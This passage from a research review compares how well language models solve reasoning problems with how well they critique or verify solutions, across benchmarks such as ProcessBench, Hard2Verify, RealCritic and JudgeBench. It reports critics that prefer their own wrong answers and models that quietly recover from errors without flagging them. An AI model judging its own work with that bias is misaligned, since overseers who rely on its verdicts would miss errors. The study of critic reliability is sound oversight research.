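The length and messiness of the material may matter more. ProcessBench solutions average about five to nine steps. DeltaBench's chains include false starts and second thoughts, and average about 4,400 tokens (word fragments) and 157 steps, which the researchers grouped into about 16 sections. All the critics did worse as the chains got longer.

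The two benchmarks also differ in how much they reward a critic for accepting solutions. About a third of the ProcessBench solutions are sound, so a critic gains by accepting those. He and colleagues selected chains that had probably gone wrong, so a critic that sees no error in one presumably scores zero for it. When they analyzed failures, they found that o1-preview often assumed a chain was correct without checking it thoroughly. Smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output tended to answer the original question instead of criticizing the answer, which partly explains their low scores (16.3 and 12.6).

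DeepSeek-R1 was also at a disadvantage because it judged some of its own work, and it did 36% worse on that than on other models' work. That can't explain the results of o1-mini and o1-preview, which wrote none of the chains.

### Frontier proofs in Hard2Verify

Later reasoning models did much better on *Hard2Verify*, which suggests that the DeltaBench result reflects early reasoning models and raw chains of thought more than reasoning models in general. *Hard2Verify* contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which require a proof. Experts labeled every step and counted a claim as wrong if the solution did not justify it properly.

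GPT-5 scored 69.7, o4-mini 57.6 and o3 57.3 on the same first-error task as ProcessBench, with the same scoring formula. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 21.3.

Older critics scored far lower than they had on ProcessBench. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5, and its published results imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound solutions and located just over 1% of the errors. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 61.2 to 16.4, about the same as Qwen2.5-7B at 16.0, so the larger model no longer had the large lead it held on ProcessBench.

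*Hard2Verify* says that the 23 prompted language models it tested as critics rank roughly in order of how well they solve very hard problems, and proposes that checking may require some minimum solving ability. But it didn't measure solving ability across those critics. Weak critics could also have failed because they applied a looser standard of proof. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, for example, approved a general claim that the solution had established for only one input.

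*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports solving scores for some of these critics on IMO-Bench, Google DeepMind's collection of olympiad-style problems. The table pairs these scores with the critics' results for six models, leaving out two whose reasoning settings may differ between the studies. Human experts graded the proofs, and the proof scores cover the easier half of the proof problems.

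| Model | Short answers correct (%) | Proof score (%) | Error location score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 45.8 | 19.5 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8 | 29.0 | 45.4 |
| o4-mini | 67.9 | 37.6 | 57.6 |
| o3 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2 | 55.2 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 69.7 |

Skill at locating errors correlates at 0.85 with proof writing (95% interval 0.14 to 0.98) and at 0.81 with short-answer performance (−0.02 to 0.98). Without Kimi K2, the weakest model on every measure, the correlations drop to 0.69 and 0.33. The borrowed scores are therefore consistent with the trend on ProcessBench but don't establish how strong it is.

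The prompt also affects the ranking. When *Hard2Verify* had critics label every step and took the first one marked wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points and Seed-OSS-36B lost nearly 12. With these scores, the correlation with proof writing becomes 0.90.

### Proving and grading by the same models

A better design tests both skills in one study, as Luong and colleagues did by having five models solve proof problems and sort 1,000 proofs into four grades, from "incorrect" to "correct". The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was by far the best prover, scoring 65.7% on the advanced proof problems, compared with 20.5% for o3. But o3 graded more proofs correctly, 54.0% compared with 50.2% for Deep Think.

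Deep Think was the best grader, though, when measured by how close its grades were to the human ones. The correlation between proving and grading is 0.32 by the earlier measure and 0.68 by distance from the human grades, and five models are too few to choose between the two. The proofs came from Google's internal models, so the Gemini graders were grading proofs from related models, while o3 was not.

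*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest comparison. It gave 11 model configurations 245 university-level problems to prove and 888 model-written proofs to judge. Experts annotated each proof in full instead of stopping at the first error, because the first error may be a harmless slip in notation while a later one ruins the argument. The critique score in the last column counts a verdict only if the critic's reasons also match the experts'. The two columns before it cover verdicts alone.

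| Model | Undergraduate proofs (%) | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 64.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 53.3 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 57.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
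| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 55.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 91.5 | 55.2 | 58.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 47.9 |

Undergraduate proof scores and critique scores correlate at 0.68 across all 11 configurations (95% interval 0.13 to 0.91), although Kong and colleagues see a mismatch between the two skills. The correlation is not far from the 0.80 on CriticBench, and it rises to 0.87 without Claude Opus 4.8.

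Opus 4.8 is a clear exception. It is the second-best prover on these problems but the third-worst critic. It accepted 62% of the invalid proofs, about as many as the two weakest provers, which could again reflect a habit of approving. Its critique score is almost 7 points lower than GPT-5.2's, although a plain average of the two verdict accuracies would put it slightly ahead.

Most of the correlation comes from the bottom of the table. Among the nine configurations that proved at least 40% of the undergraduate problems, r is just 0.08, so proving scores were little help in predicting which was the better critic. GLM-5.2 scored 20 points lower than GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort on proving but came within 2 points of it on critique. Correlations usually shrink when the models are more alike, so the low r doesn't show that the two abilities are unrelated among stronger provers.

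Better provers also tended to be stricter when judging proofs. Proof scores correlate at 0.62 with the share of invalid proofs a model rejects, but at −0.54 with the share of valid proofs it accepts. Kong and colleagues suggest that strong provers sometimes reject a proof over a minor flaw.

The solving scores have weaknesses too. An automatic verifier graded the proofs, and the researchers trained it from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, one of the models under test. Two of the 11 configurations are the same model at different effort levels.

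The mismatch also appears outside pure mathematics. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 200 engineering problems about trusses (frameworks of connected bars) and on student solutions with deliberately inserted errors. The best solvers were not necessarily the most reliable at finding the errors, although solving scores varied widely, from 64.5% to 95.5% even among models released in July 2026.

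### How much solving ability a grader needs

Other recent studies don't report solving scores but compare critics of very different strength. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had two frontier models and four smaller open ones judge olympiad proofs. They averaged the true positive and true negative rates, so chance is 50%. The best frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 87.7% and Qwen3.5-35B got 76.6%, a smaller gap than their reputations as solvers might suggest.

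Nearly all of this gap came from the smaller models accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated and endorsed a proof's faulty reasoning. At other times they filled a hole in the argument themselves and then judged the proof complete.

Naik and colleagues made use of the second habit with a prompt that tells the critic to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. They combined such specialized prompts with general ones in a panel of 12 calls, and accepted a proof if at least 8 approved it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, above the frontier models. The frontier models didn't get the panel, so the comparison isn't quite even. But the gain shows that prompting and voting can remove a fair part of a small model's deficit as a critic without changing the model, and so without changing what it can solve.

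Correlations based on a single prompt are fragile, because the choice of prompt changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by as much as 27 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models.

GPT-5 comes close to human judges at deciding whether a proof is correct, but models fall further short at awarding partial credit. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 89.3% of 292 model-written proofs, compared with 90.4% for human judges on a larger set. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six USA Mathematical Olympiad problems and asked models to grade each solution from 0 to 7. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, two human experts agreed at 0.76, while no model got above 0.53 when it saw only the problem and the solution.

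Ospanov and colleagues attribute these low scores partly to the critic's need to work out a correct solution first. They also ran the critics with a reference solution and a marking scheme, which should have closed most of the gap to the experts if inability to solve the problems were the main obstacle. Agreement rose by only 0.06 on average, and GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did worse with this material. The estimate is rough because it rests on 48 graded solutions, but much of the gap seems to have come from something other than not knowing the answer.

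## What changes when RealCritic scores a critique by the correction it produces?

On RealCritic, the correlation between solving and critique almost disappears in the overall averages, although it looks strong on some of the eight datasets. Tang and colleagues tested only six models, so neither result is reliable. Correction scores also partly measure solving, because the critic writes the correction. Other researchers have a separate model write it, which reduces this overlap, but the critic can still give that model the answer in its critique.

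### What the human check of verdicts found

In the human check that Tang and colleagues ran on CriticBench critiques, 26.0% of the sample had a right verdict but low quality. The same critiques make up 32% of those with right verdicts and 86% of those with low quality, so the three figures are easy to confuse. Together with the 81.3% of verdicts that were right, they imply this breakdown of the sample:

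| | Low-quality critique (%) | High-quality critique (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 26.0 | 55.3 |
| Wrong verdict | about 4.2 | about 14.5 |

The 86% is only slightly above the share of right verdicts in the whole sample, so it is less damning than it sounds. High-quality critiques reached the right verdict about 79% of the time, a little less often than low-quality ones. This odd result probably comes from the labelling rule, which counts a consistently wrong critique as high quality. The label seems to measure whether the analysis supports the verdict, not whether either is correct.

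About a third of the right verdicts therefore had poor support, so a verdict score overstates how much checking a critic did. Verdict scores may still rank models in the right order. The order would be wrong only if some critics got many more of their right verdicts by luck than others did.

### How the correction score works

RealCritic draws on five sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH, College Math, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench) and three sets of mainly scientific questions (ARC, MMLU-STEM and GPQA). With half of the given solutions wrong, the correction score in cross-critique works out as

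score = 50 + (F − S) / 2

where F is the percentage of wrong solutions that the critic fixes and S is the percentage of right solutions that it spoils. A cautious critic that fixes 30% and spoils 2% scores 64, and so does an eager one that fixes 60% and spoils 32%. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to review their answers to scientific questions, counts these changes separately for this reason, so that a real correction doesn't look the same as an answer that was right all along.

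The 50% baseline for changing nothing is too easy for strong solvers to beat. A model that can solve 80% of the problems alone would score about 80% by ignoring the given solution and starting from scratch, without critiquing anything.

### Is o1-mini really so much better as a critic?

Tang and colleagues mainly find that o1-mini, the only reasoning model of the six, critiques far better than models that solve problems about equally well. In self-critique, some of the other models scored below their original solving scores. Taken at face value, this gives o1-mini a large positive residual and suggests that learning to reason at length helps critique more than it helps solving.

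However, o1-mini's solving score looks too low. Its average of 59.3 includes 20.1 on College Math and 68.1 on ARC, a set of school science questions on which strong models of the time usually scored above 90. Its scores on both sets were much higher after self-critique. Self-critique could have produced these increases, but it's hard to see why o1-mini would miss a third of the school science questions the first time.

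Answer formatting is a more likely cause, although this is an inference. The prompt asks for the final answer in a box, presumably so that a program can find it. One sample response in the paper, from an unnamed model, leaves out the box. If o1-mini often left out the box when solving but included it when correcting, the grader would have marked many right answers wrong in the solving test only. If it had scored 90 on ARC and 40 on College Math, for example, its solving average would be 64.5, and part of its apparent advantage as a critic would disappear.

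### Correlations on each dataset

The correlations below are new calculations from the published scores of Tang and colleagues. They compare solving with cross-critique across the six models.

| Dataset | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 0.84 | 0.09 to 0.98 |
| GPQA | 0.68 | −0.29 to 0.96 |
| MATH | 0.60 | −0.41 to 0.95 |
| Minerva Math | 0.24 | −0.71 to 0.88 |
| MMLU-STEM | 0.20 | −0.73 to 0.87 |
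| ARC | −0.45 | −0.92 to 0.57 |
| College Math | −0.45 | −0.92 to 0.57 |
| GSM8K | −0.73 | −0.97 to 0.20 |
| Average of all eight | 0.03 | −0.80 to 0.82 |

With six models, the interval around the correlation of 0.03 is wide enough to include the 0.80 on CriticBench, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Leaving out o1-mini raises the correlation to 0.31 and widens the interval (−0.79 to 0.94).

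The result for OlympiadBench is no more reliable. It is the only one of the eight datasets whose interval excludes zero. If solving and critique were unrelated on all eight, and the datasets were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one correlation this far from zero.

The correlations are highest on OlympiadBench, GPQA and MATH, which are fairly hard, and negative on GSM8K, ARC and College Math. o1-mini's solving score looks suspiciously low on ARC and College Math, and a good critic with a solving score that is too low will reduce the correlation. GSM8K is easy enough for models of this strength that small differences in solving may be mostly noise. The harder sets may therefore give the better estimate, but this explanation was formed after seeing the results and would need testing on more models.

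The six models' average solving and self-critique scores correlate at 0.76 (−0.13 to 0.97). This is very weak evidence about critique ability, because in self-critique each model starts from its own answers. If all six models left their answers unchanged, the correlation would be 1.

### Corrections without visible critiques

Tang and colleagues added a check to discourage models from solving problems from scratch. It tests whether a model has really critiqued the solution it was given. In their sample, 98 of 100 outputs passed, but the benchmark does not require the check.

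A pass rate of 98% makes it unlikely that the models were openly skipping the critique. But a model could still solve the problem first, compare its answer with the given one, and write a critique to fit. That critique would pass the check even though the model had found the error only by knowing the answer. Tang and colleagues also ran a test with wrong solutions only. This removes the credit for leaving right answers alone, but it makes solving matter even more, because every point then requires a new right answer.

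The low average correlation is weak evidence that the critics weren't just solving each problem from scratch. If they had been, their solving and cross-critique scores would have been nearly the same, but faulty solving scores could hide such a match.

A model can also recover from an error without pointing it out. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four open models. In one case the reasoning reached the wrong answer, $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18. Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 series recovered this way on 55% to 78% of the GSM8K problems, and corrected the mistake in their visible reasoning on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B visibly corrected 42.7% of the GSM8K mistakes.

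Phan and colleagues interpret the silent recoveries as a hidden critique ability. To check whether the models were simply solving the problem again, they hid the question and left only the flawed reasoning, and some recoveries still occurred. Either way, a right final answer doesn't show that the model could have said where the error was, which an overseer would want to know. The planted mistakes may also be unusually easy to recover from. When the models reasoned normally, wrong reasoning followed by a right answer made up at most 1.9% of cases.

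### Finding an error and fixing it

A low correction score is ambiguous too, since the critic may have missed the error or found it but failed to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and fixing errors separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to put four words in alphabetical order. It worked out that "phone" comes before "ponderosa" but left "hypochlorite" out of the list.

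People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where such errors were. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly identified the step with the error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.87% of cases.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix errors without having to find them, the researchers cut each of its solutions off just before the first error and had it write a different step and continue from there. As a control, they also cut the solutions at random steps.

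| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location (%) | Wrong answers fixed, random location (%) | Right answers spoiled, true location (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 |
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Closing nested brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 |

When PaLM 2 was told where the error was, it fixed 7 to 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers than when it retried from a random step. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding errors is the main bottleneck. However, their title somewhat overstates how well the model fixes errors, because PaLM 2 still failed to correct 56% to 82% of the wrong answers after learning the error's location. It had only one retry and no explanation of the error. Still, a correction score would have counted all of those cases as failed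 critiques, even if the critic had located every error.

Newer models show a similar gap between unaided and guided revision. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and graded the answers against checklists of about ten items each. When the models revised their own answers without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over five rounds and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Claude Opus 4.1 gained almost 80 points, reaching 98.4%, when it was told which checklist items it had missed. But Lee and colleagues wrote many of the checklists from reference answers, so naming a missed item can give away part of the solution as well as show what the answer lacks.

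*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models have trouble locating the first mistake in a student's solution even when given the reference solution. This is consistent with the small benefit Ospanov and colleagues saw from reference solutions in proof grading.

### Having another model write the correction

Keeping the correcting model fixed and changing only the critic can reduce the influence of the critic's own problem-solving ability. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for programming. The fixed solver, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 7.88% of the problems in CodeContests, a set of competition tasks. That rose to 8.36% when it revised its programs using its own critiques, and to 10.67% when it used critiques from GPT-4o instead. GPT-4o solves 20.61% of the problems by itself.

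The better solver was also the more useful critic, but its lead as a critic was much smaller than its lead as a solver. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder that Xie and colleagues had trained as a critic did slightly better than GPT-4o, at 11.76%. The difference is about two problems per run. On two easier sets of programming tasks, all three critics scored within 1.4 points of each other.

Xie and colleagues also compared untrained critics of three sizes, giving each the results of running the programs. On average, critiques from the 7-billion-parameter model made solvers worse, while those from the 14- and 32-billion models improved them by similar amounts. The individual results vary widely, so they support little more than the claim that very small critics can make solvers worse.

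An experiment in *DeepCritic* (2025) shows that a separate corrector doesn't help if the critic gives away the answer. Two critics with 7 billion parameters reviewed Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to MATH problems, and Qwen2.5-7B then revised the ones they rejected. The DeepCritic model, trained to examine each step, located errors better, averaging 67.1 on six test sets compared with 63.4 for a small DeepSeek-R1 model. But the DeepSeek model's critiques raised the solver's accuracy from 74.0% to 80.0%, compared with only 77.2% for DeepCritic's.

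The researchers told the DeepSeek model to stop at the first wrong step, but it often continued to the end and worked out the correct answer, which the solver could then copy. This unfair advantage would have made it look like the better critic on a correction score alone. The researchers listed its results separately because its own problem-solving had influenced them so much.

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) screened their training examples for critiques that risked revealing the solution. They trained critics on about 10,000 examples and tested them on the AIME 2025, a competition for American school students. For a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B, verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The trained critics often located the error and then gave vague advice or repeated the question.

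Some of that improvement in verdicts may not be real. Qwen2.5-14B got about 86% of these problems wrong, so a critic that rejected everything would have been right about 86% of the time on a typical sample of its answers. The study's second pair of models provides a clearer test, because its solver was right about half the time. For that pair, verdict accuracy rose from 71.5% to 78.9%, but the score after revision fell slightly, from 52.1% to 51.4%. Better verdicts did not bring better corrections, which supports the original objection to verdict scoring. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a single similar case, where a half-trained critic spotted the error but made a poor suggestion that led the solver to another wrong answer.

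Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, found little benefit from critiques in general. They had solvers revise their answers up to nine times using critiques from six models trained as judges. With every judge, revision did worse on average than the better of two simpler methods: keeping the solver's first answer, or having the judge choose among ten answers. Some judges praised wrong solutions for being easy to follow, and others complained about the style of right ones.

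Across the six judges, skill at choosing among answers correlates negatively (−0.78) with the benefit of their critiques, but the scoring could account for most of that correlation. Zhou and colleagues compare the revised answers with the ones the same judge had chosen, so when a judge chooses well, the revised answers are compared with better ones. Critiques can help more than they did here. In *CompassJudger-2* (2025), one judge's critiques improved every solver's answers, while another's often made them worse.

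The corrector also affects the score. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that solvers often fail to take up feedback, and that sampling their answers differently helped only modestly. A good critique can therefore score badly because the corrector didn't use it. A bad critique can also score well if the corrector would have fixed the answer anyway, so a fair test needs a control in which the corrector tries again without a critique. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) includes this control for simulated shopping and science tasks, where critiques consistently helped more than a plain retry.

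How much a critique improves the correction depends heavily on the corrector's strength. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback raised the share of planted problems fixed in a set of responses from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model (9 points) and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one (35 points).

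## Does the link hold across larger sets of models and problems?

In larger studies, better solvers still judge solutions more accurately overall, and this holds in mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic. But much of their advantage seems to come from accepting correct solutions rather than catching wrong ones. The correlation is weaker or harder to interpret when models judge their own answers, when strong solvers wrote the solutions, and when the problems are very hard or very easy for the models studied.

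### Twenty-one critics on nine datasets

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared solving with critique in the 21 post-trained models, which developers had trained further after their initial training on raw text. Six of the nine datasets were existing collections of mathematics, commonsense, science and social science questions. The researchers generated the other three: sudokus with 12 empty cells, multiplications of 4 × 4 matrices, and logic formulas for which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Each critic reasoned in writing before giving its verdict.

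The study grouped each critic's verdicts by whether the solution came from the critic itself, another model in its family, or a model from a different family. Critics that solved problems more accurately tended to give more accurate verdicts.

For self-critique, a correlation between critique and solving ability is almost guaranteed, because a model that approves all its own answers has a verdict accuracy equal to its solving score. Verdicts on answers from the same model family have this problem to a lesser degree, because models in a strong model's family are often strong too.

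Solutions from other model families give a fairer test. On these, better solvers accepted only slightly fewer wrong solutions, so most of their higher verdict accuracy probably came from accepting more right ones. Larger models also consistently rejected fewer right solutions, but they often accepted more wrong ones. The Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern on ProcessBench. An overseer mostly needs a critic to catch errors, and problem-solving ability looks less closely linked to catching errors than to verdict accuracy.

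Better solvers accepted more of the wrong solutions when those solutions came from themselves or their own model family. Lu and colleagues think critics are biased toward solutions that resemble their own. To test this, they measured how similar the solutions from 12 of the models were. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, critics accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more like the solver's. Similarity may not be the cause, though, because two strong models may write similar solutions, and a strong solver's errors are harder for any critic to spot.

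The 21 models are also less varied than they look, because 17 of them are either Qwen models or DeepSeek models built on Qwen. A critic from "another family" is therefore often fairly closely related to the model it critiques.

### Two critics with the same accuracy

Verdict accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a critic is, even where it rises with problem-solving ability. In a hypothetical example, a solver writes 100 solutions, 60 of them correct, and two critics judge them all.

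| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted (of 60) | 58 | 42 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (of 40) | 20 | 4 |
| Verdict accuracy | 78% | 78% |
| Accepted solutions that are right | 58 of 78 (74.4%) | 42 of 46 (91.3%) |
| Verifier gain | +14.4 points | +31.3 points |

Both critics give 78 right verdicts, but B's gain is more than twice as large. In general, let p be the solver's accuracy, T the share of right solutions that the critic accepts, and F the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Then:

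gain = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F) − p

For a given solver, the gain depends only on the ratio of T to F. Critic A is 1.9 times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one, and critic B is 7 times as likely. B therefore gives the larger gain even though it rejects 18 right solutions, because it almost never accepts a wrong one.

Lu and colleagues intend the gain to predict what happens when a solver keeps trying until the critic accepts an answer. This would take more work from the solver, about 1.3 attempts per accepted answer with critic A and 2.2 with critic B. The prediction assumes that the solver sometimes gets each problem right. If it always fails on the same 40 problems, no number of attempts will help, whatever the formula predicts. To test the formula, the researchers let 12 of the models retry up to nine times. The results were noisy where gains were small, but otherwise followed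 the predicted trends.

Gains were smallest when models critiqued their own answers, and in that setting they were no larger for better solvers, so a model can become much better at solving problems without becoming more useful for checking its own answers. When critics judged models from their own family, gains rose slightly with solving accuracy. Gains were largest when critics judged models from other families.

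Part of the advantage of critiquing across families may come from which critics and solvers are paired. When a Qwen3 critic reviews solutions from other families, the solvers are mostly weaker, so they have more room for improvement and make more obvious errors. For a Llama 3 critic, most solvers from other families are stronger than the Llama 3 solvers. A cleaner comparison would give every critic the same solutions from a family that none of them belongs to.

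### Self-critique and pretraining compute

An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (2024), reached a more optimistic conclusion about self-critique. It measured the gap between checking and solving by how much models improved when they filtered their own answers, which is essentially the verifier gain for a model acting as its own critic. It found that this gap grew with pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training.

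However, the trend depended on how the models checked their answers. An appendix to *Mind the Gap* lists several setups in which the gap showed no clear relation to compute. The table below compares two checking methods for Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K. One column gives the gain when the model reasoned in writing and then gave a yes-or-no verdict. The other gives the gain when it rated its answers in a multiple-choice format and kept those above the 70th percentile.

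| Parameters | Problems solved (%) | Gain with written reasoning (points) | Gain with multiple choice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | −0.02 | −0.62 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 1.58 | 3.06 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 2.36 | 4.85 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 4.07 | 7.18 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | 1.79 | −2.04 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | 3.07 | −0.22 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 3.55 | 4.84 |

In a new calculation from these figures, the correlation between solving and gain is 0.79 with written reasoning (95% interval 0.09 to 0.97) but only 0.14 with multiple choice (−0.69 to 0.81). Both correlations use the same models and problems.

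Lu and colleagues say their results don't really contradict those of the earlier *Mind the Gap*, because it studied older base models. In their data, the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families gained something from self-critique, while Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing.

They suggest that the newer models already check their work while solving, so a separate round of checking finds few remaining errors. To test this, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which appeared in 73% to 96% of solutions from the newer families and 1% to 2% of those from the older ones. The newer models therefore write as if they were checking, but not every "wait" necessarily led to a real check. They also suggest that post-training makes a model's answers to the same problem more alike, so trying again is less likely to produce a better one.

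How the gain is measured may also matter. In the table, the 72-billion-parameter model gains fewer percentage points than the 7-billion one (3.55 against 4.07), but it also has far fewer wrong answers to correct. As a share of wrong answers, its gain is 14%, compared with 9% for the smaller model. Measuring in points, as Lu and colleagues do, makes strong solvers look worse at self-critique than measuring in shares would.

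### Choosing between a model's own answer and another's

Some researchers compare the two skills on the same questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Each model saw a question with two unlabeled answers, its own and another model's, and had to say which was better. The researchers ran each comparison with the answers in both orders and counted only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

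| Dataset | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 0.90 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.80 | 0.37 to 0.94 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.71 | 0.19 to 0.92 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that better solvers are generally better judges. But every pair includes the critic's own answer, so a model could score well by always choosing its own answer if it solves far more problems than its opponent.

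The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, came close to always choosing its own answer. Against Mistral-7B on MATH500, it chose the right answer 98.8% of the time, but whenever Mistral-7B was right and Qwen was wrong, Qwen still preferred its own answer. Such cases made up at most 1.2% of the pairs, so they barely affected the score. The same thing happened with four of the other six opponents. Across all seven, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer in 86% of cases on average, but chose correctly in 92% of all pairs.

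Favoring its own answers helps a critic much less when the opponent is strong. On the programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 76.7% over all opponents, compared with 49.3% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Against GPT-4o, the larger model scored 42.1% and the smaller one 44.3%. The correlations with problem-solving would probably be lower if the critic's own answer were wrong in half the pairs of every comparison.

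Chen and colleagues measured this bias and found that, on mathematics and general knowledge, better solvers were more likely to stick with their own answer when it was wrong. This agrees with what Lu and colleagues saw in self-critique. But the effect shrank when critics could reason before choosing. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B preferred its own wrong answers in 56.9% of cases when it gave only a verdict and in 19.3% when it reasoned first. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 71.0% to 56.2%. The three correlations above were measured without this reasoning, so they may not hold for critics that reason first.

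### Judging pairs of answers from one solver

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) avoided most of the self-preference problem by having GPT-4o write both answers in each pair. They kept only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This produced 350 difficult pairs in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Four models then judged the pairs and answered the same questions.

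| Model | Questions solved (%) | Pairs judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 |

Tan and colleagues call the two skills "highly correlated". Across the four models, r is 0.99, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to almost 1. Much of the correlation also depends on Gemini being last at both tasks.

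The prompt also makes judging depend partly on solving, because it tells the critic to write its own answer first and then compare the two given answers with it. When GPT-4o received a simpler prompt that asked only for a preference, its judging score fell from 56.6% to 50.9%. A critic that follows the longer prompt will tend to judge correctly when it has solved the question, so its judging and solving scores are unlikely to be completely independent.

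The similar percentages in the two columns don't mean that judging is as hard as solving. A judge has only two answers to choose from but must usually pick the right one in both orders to get credit, so a model that guessed at random each time would score about 25%. The totals also combine subjects with very different results. All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it, but solved coding questions better than they judged them. Gemini solved 64.3% of the coding questions but judged only 26.2% of the pairs correctly, which is about what it would score by guessing.

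A wider test of critics on these pairs included models without solving scores. In that test, OpenAI's o3-mini judged 70.6% of the pairs correctly at its low reasoning setting, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. The model's training was the same at all three settings, so a correlation that includes o3-mini depends on which setting the researchers choose for both solving and judging.

The test also included reward models, which developers train to score answers numerically. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B picked the right answer in 62.3% of the pairs, compared with 40.9% for the ordinary model. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can train a weak model into a specialized verifier that judges a stronger one.

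However, the comparison favors the reward model. It scores each answer separately, so its verdict can't change with the order of the answers, and random guessing would get 50%. On coding, it got exactly 50%, as did three of the other four reward models. The reward models also have no problem-solving scores, so their results don't show how far their critique and problem-solving abilities differ.

### How difficulty changes the correlation

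*Variation in Verification* has the most careful design of the larger studies. It tested GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, each as both solver and critic. Every model answered each of 4,444 problems 64 times. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning (drawing logical conclusions from written passages and answering hard science questions).

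To test critique, the researchers picked eight solutions per problem from each solver, four right and four wrong where possible. They scored each critic by the average of its true positive and true negative rates, so a critic that accepts every solution scores only 50%, however good the solvers are.

Across all problems, solving and critique ability were strongly correlated in each subject, and the relation was nearly linear in mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers then sorted the problems by difficulty, defined as the average success rate of the 15 models.

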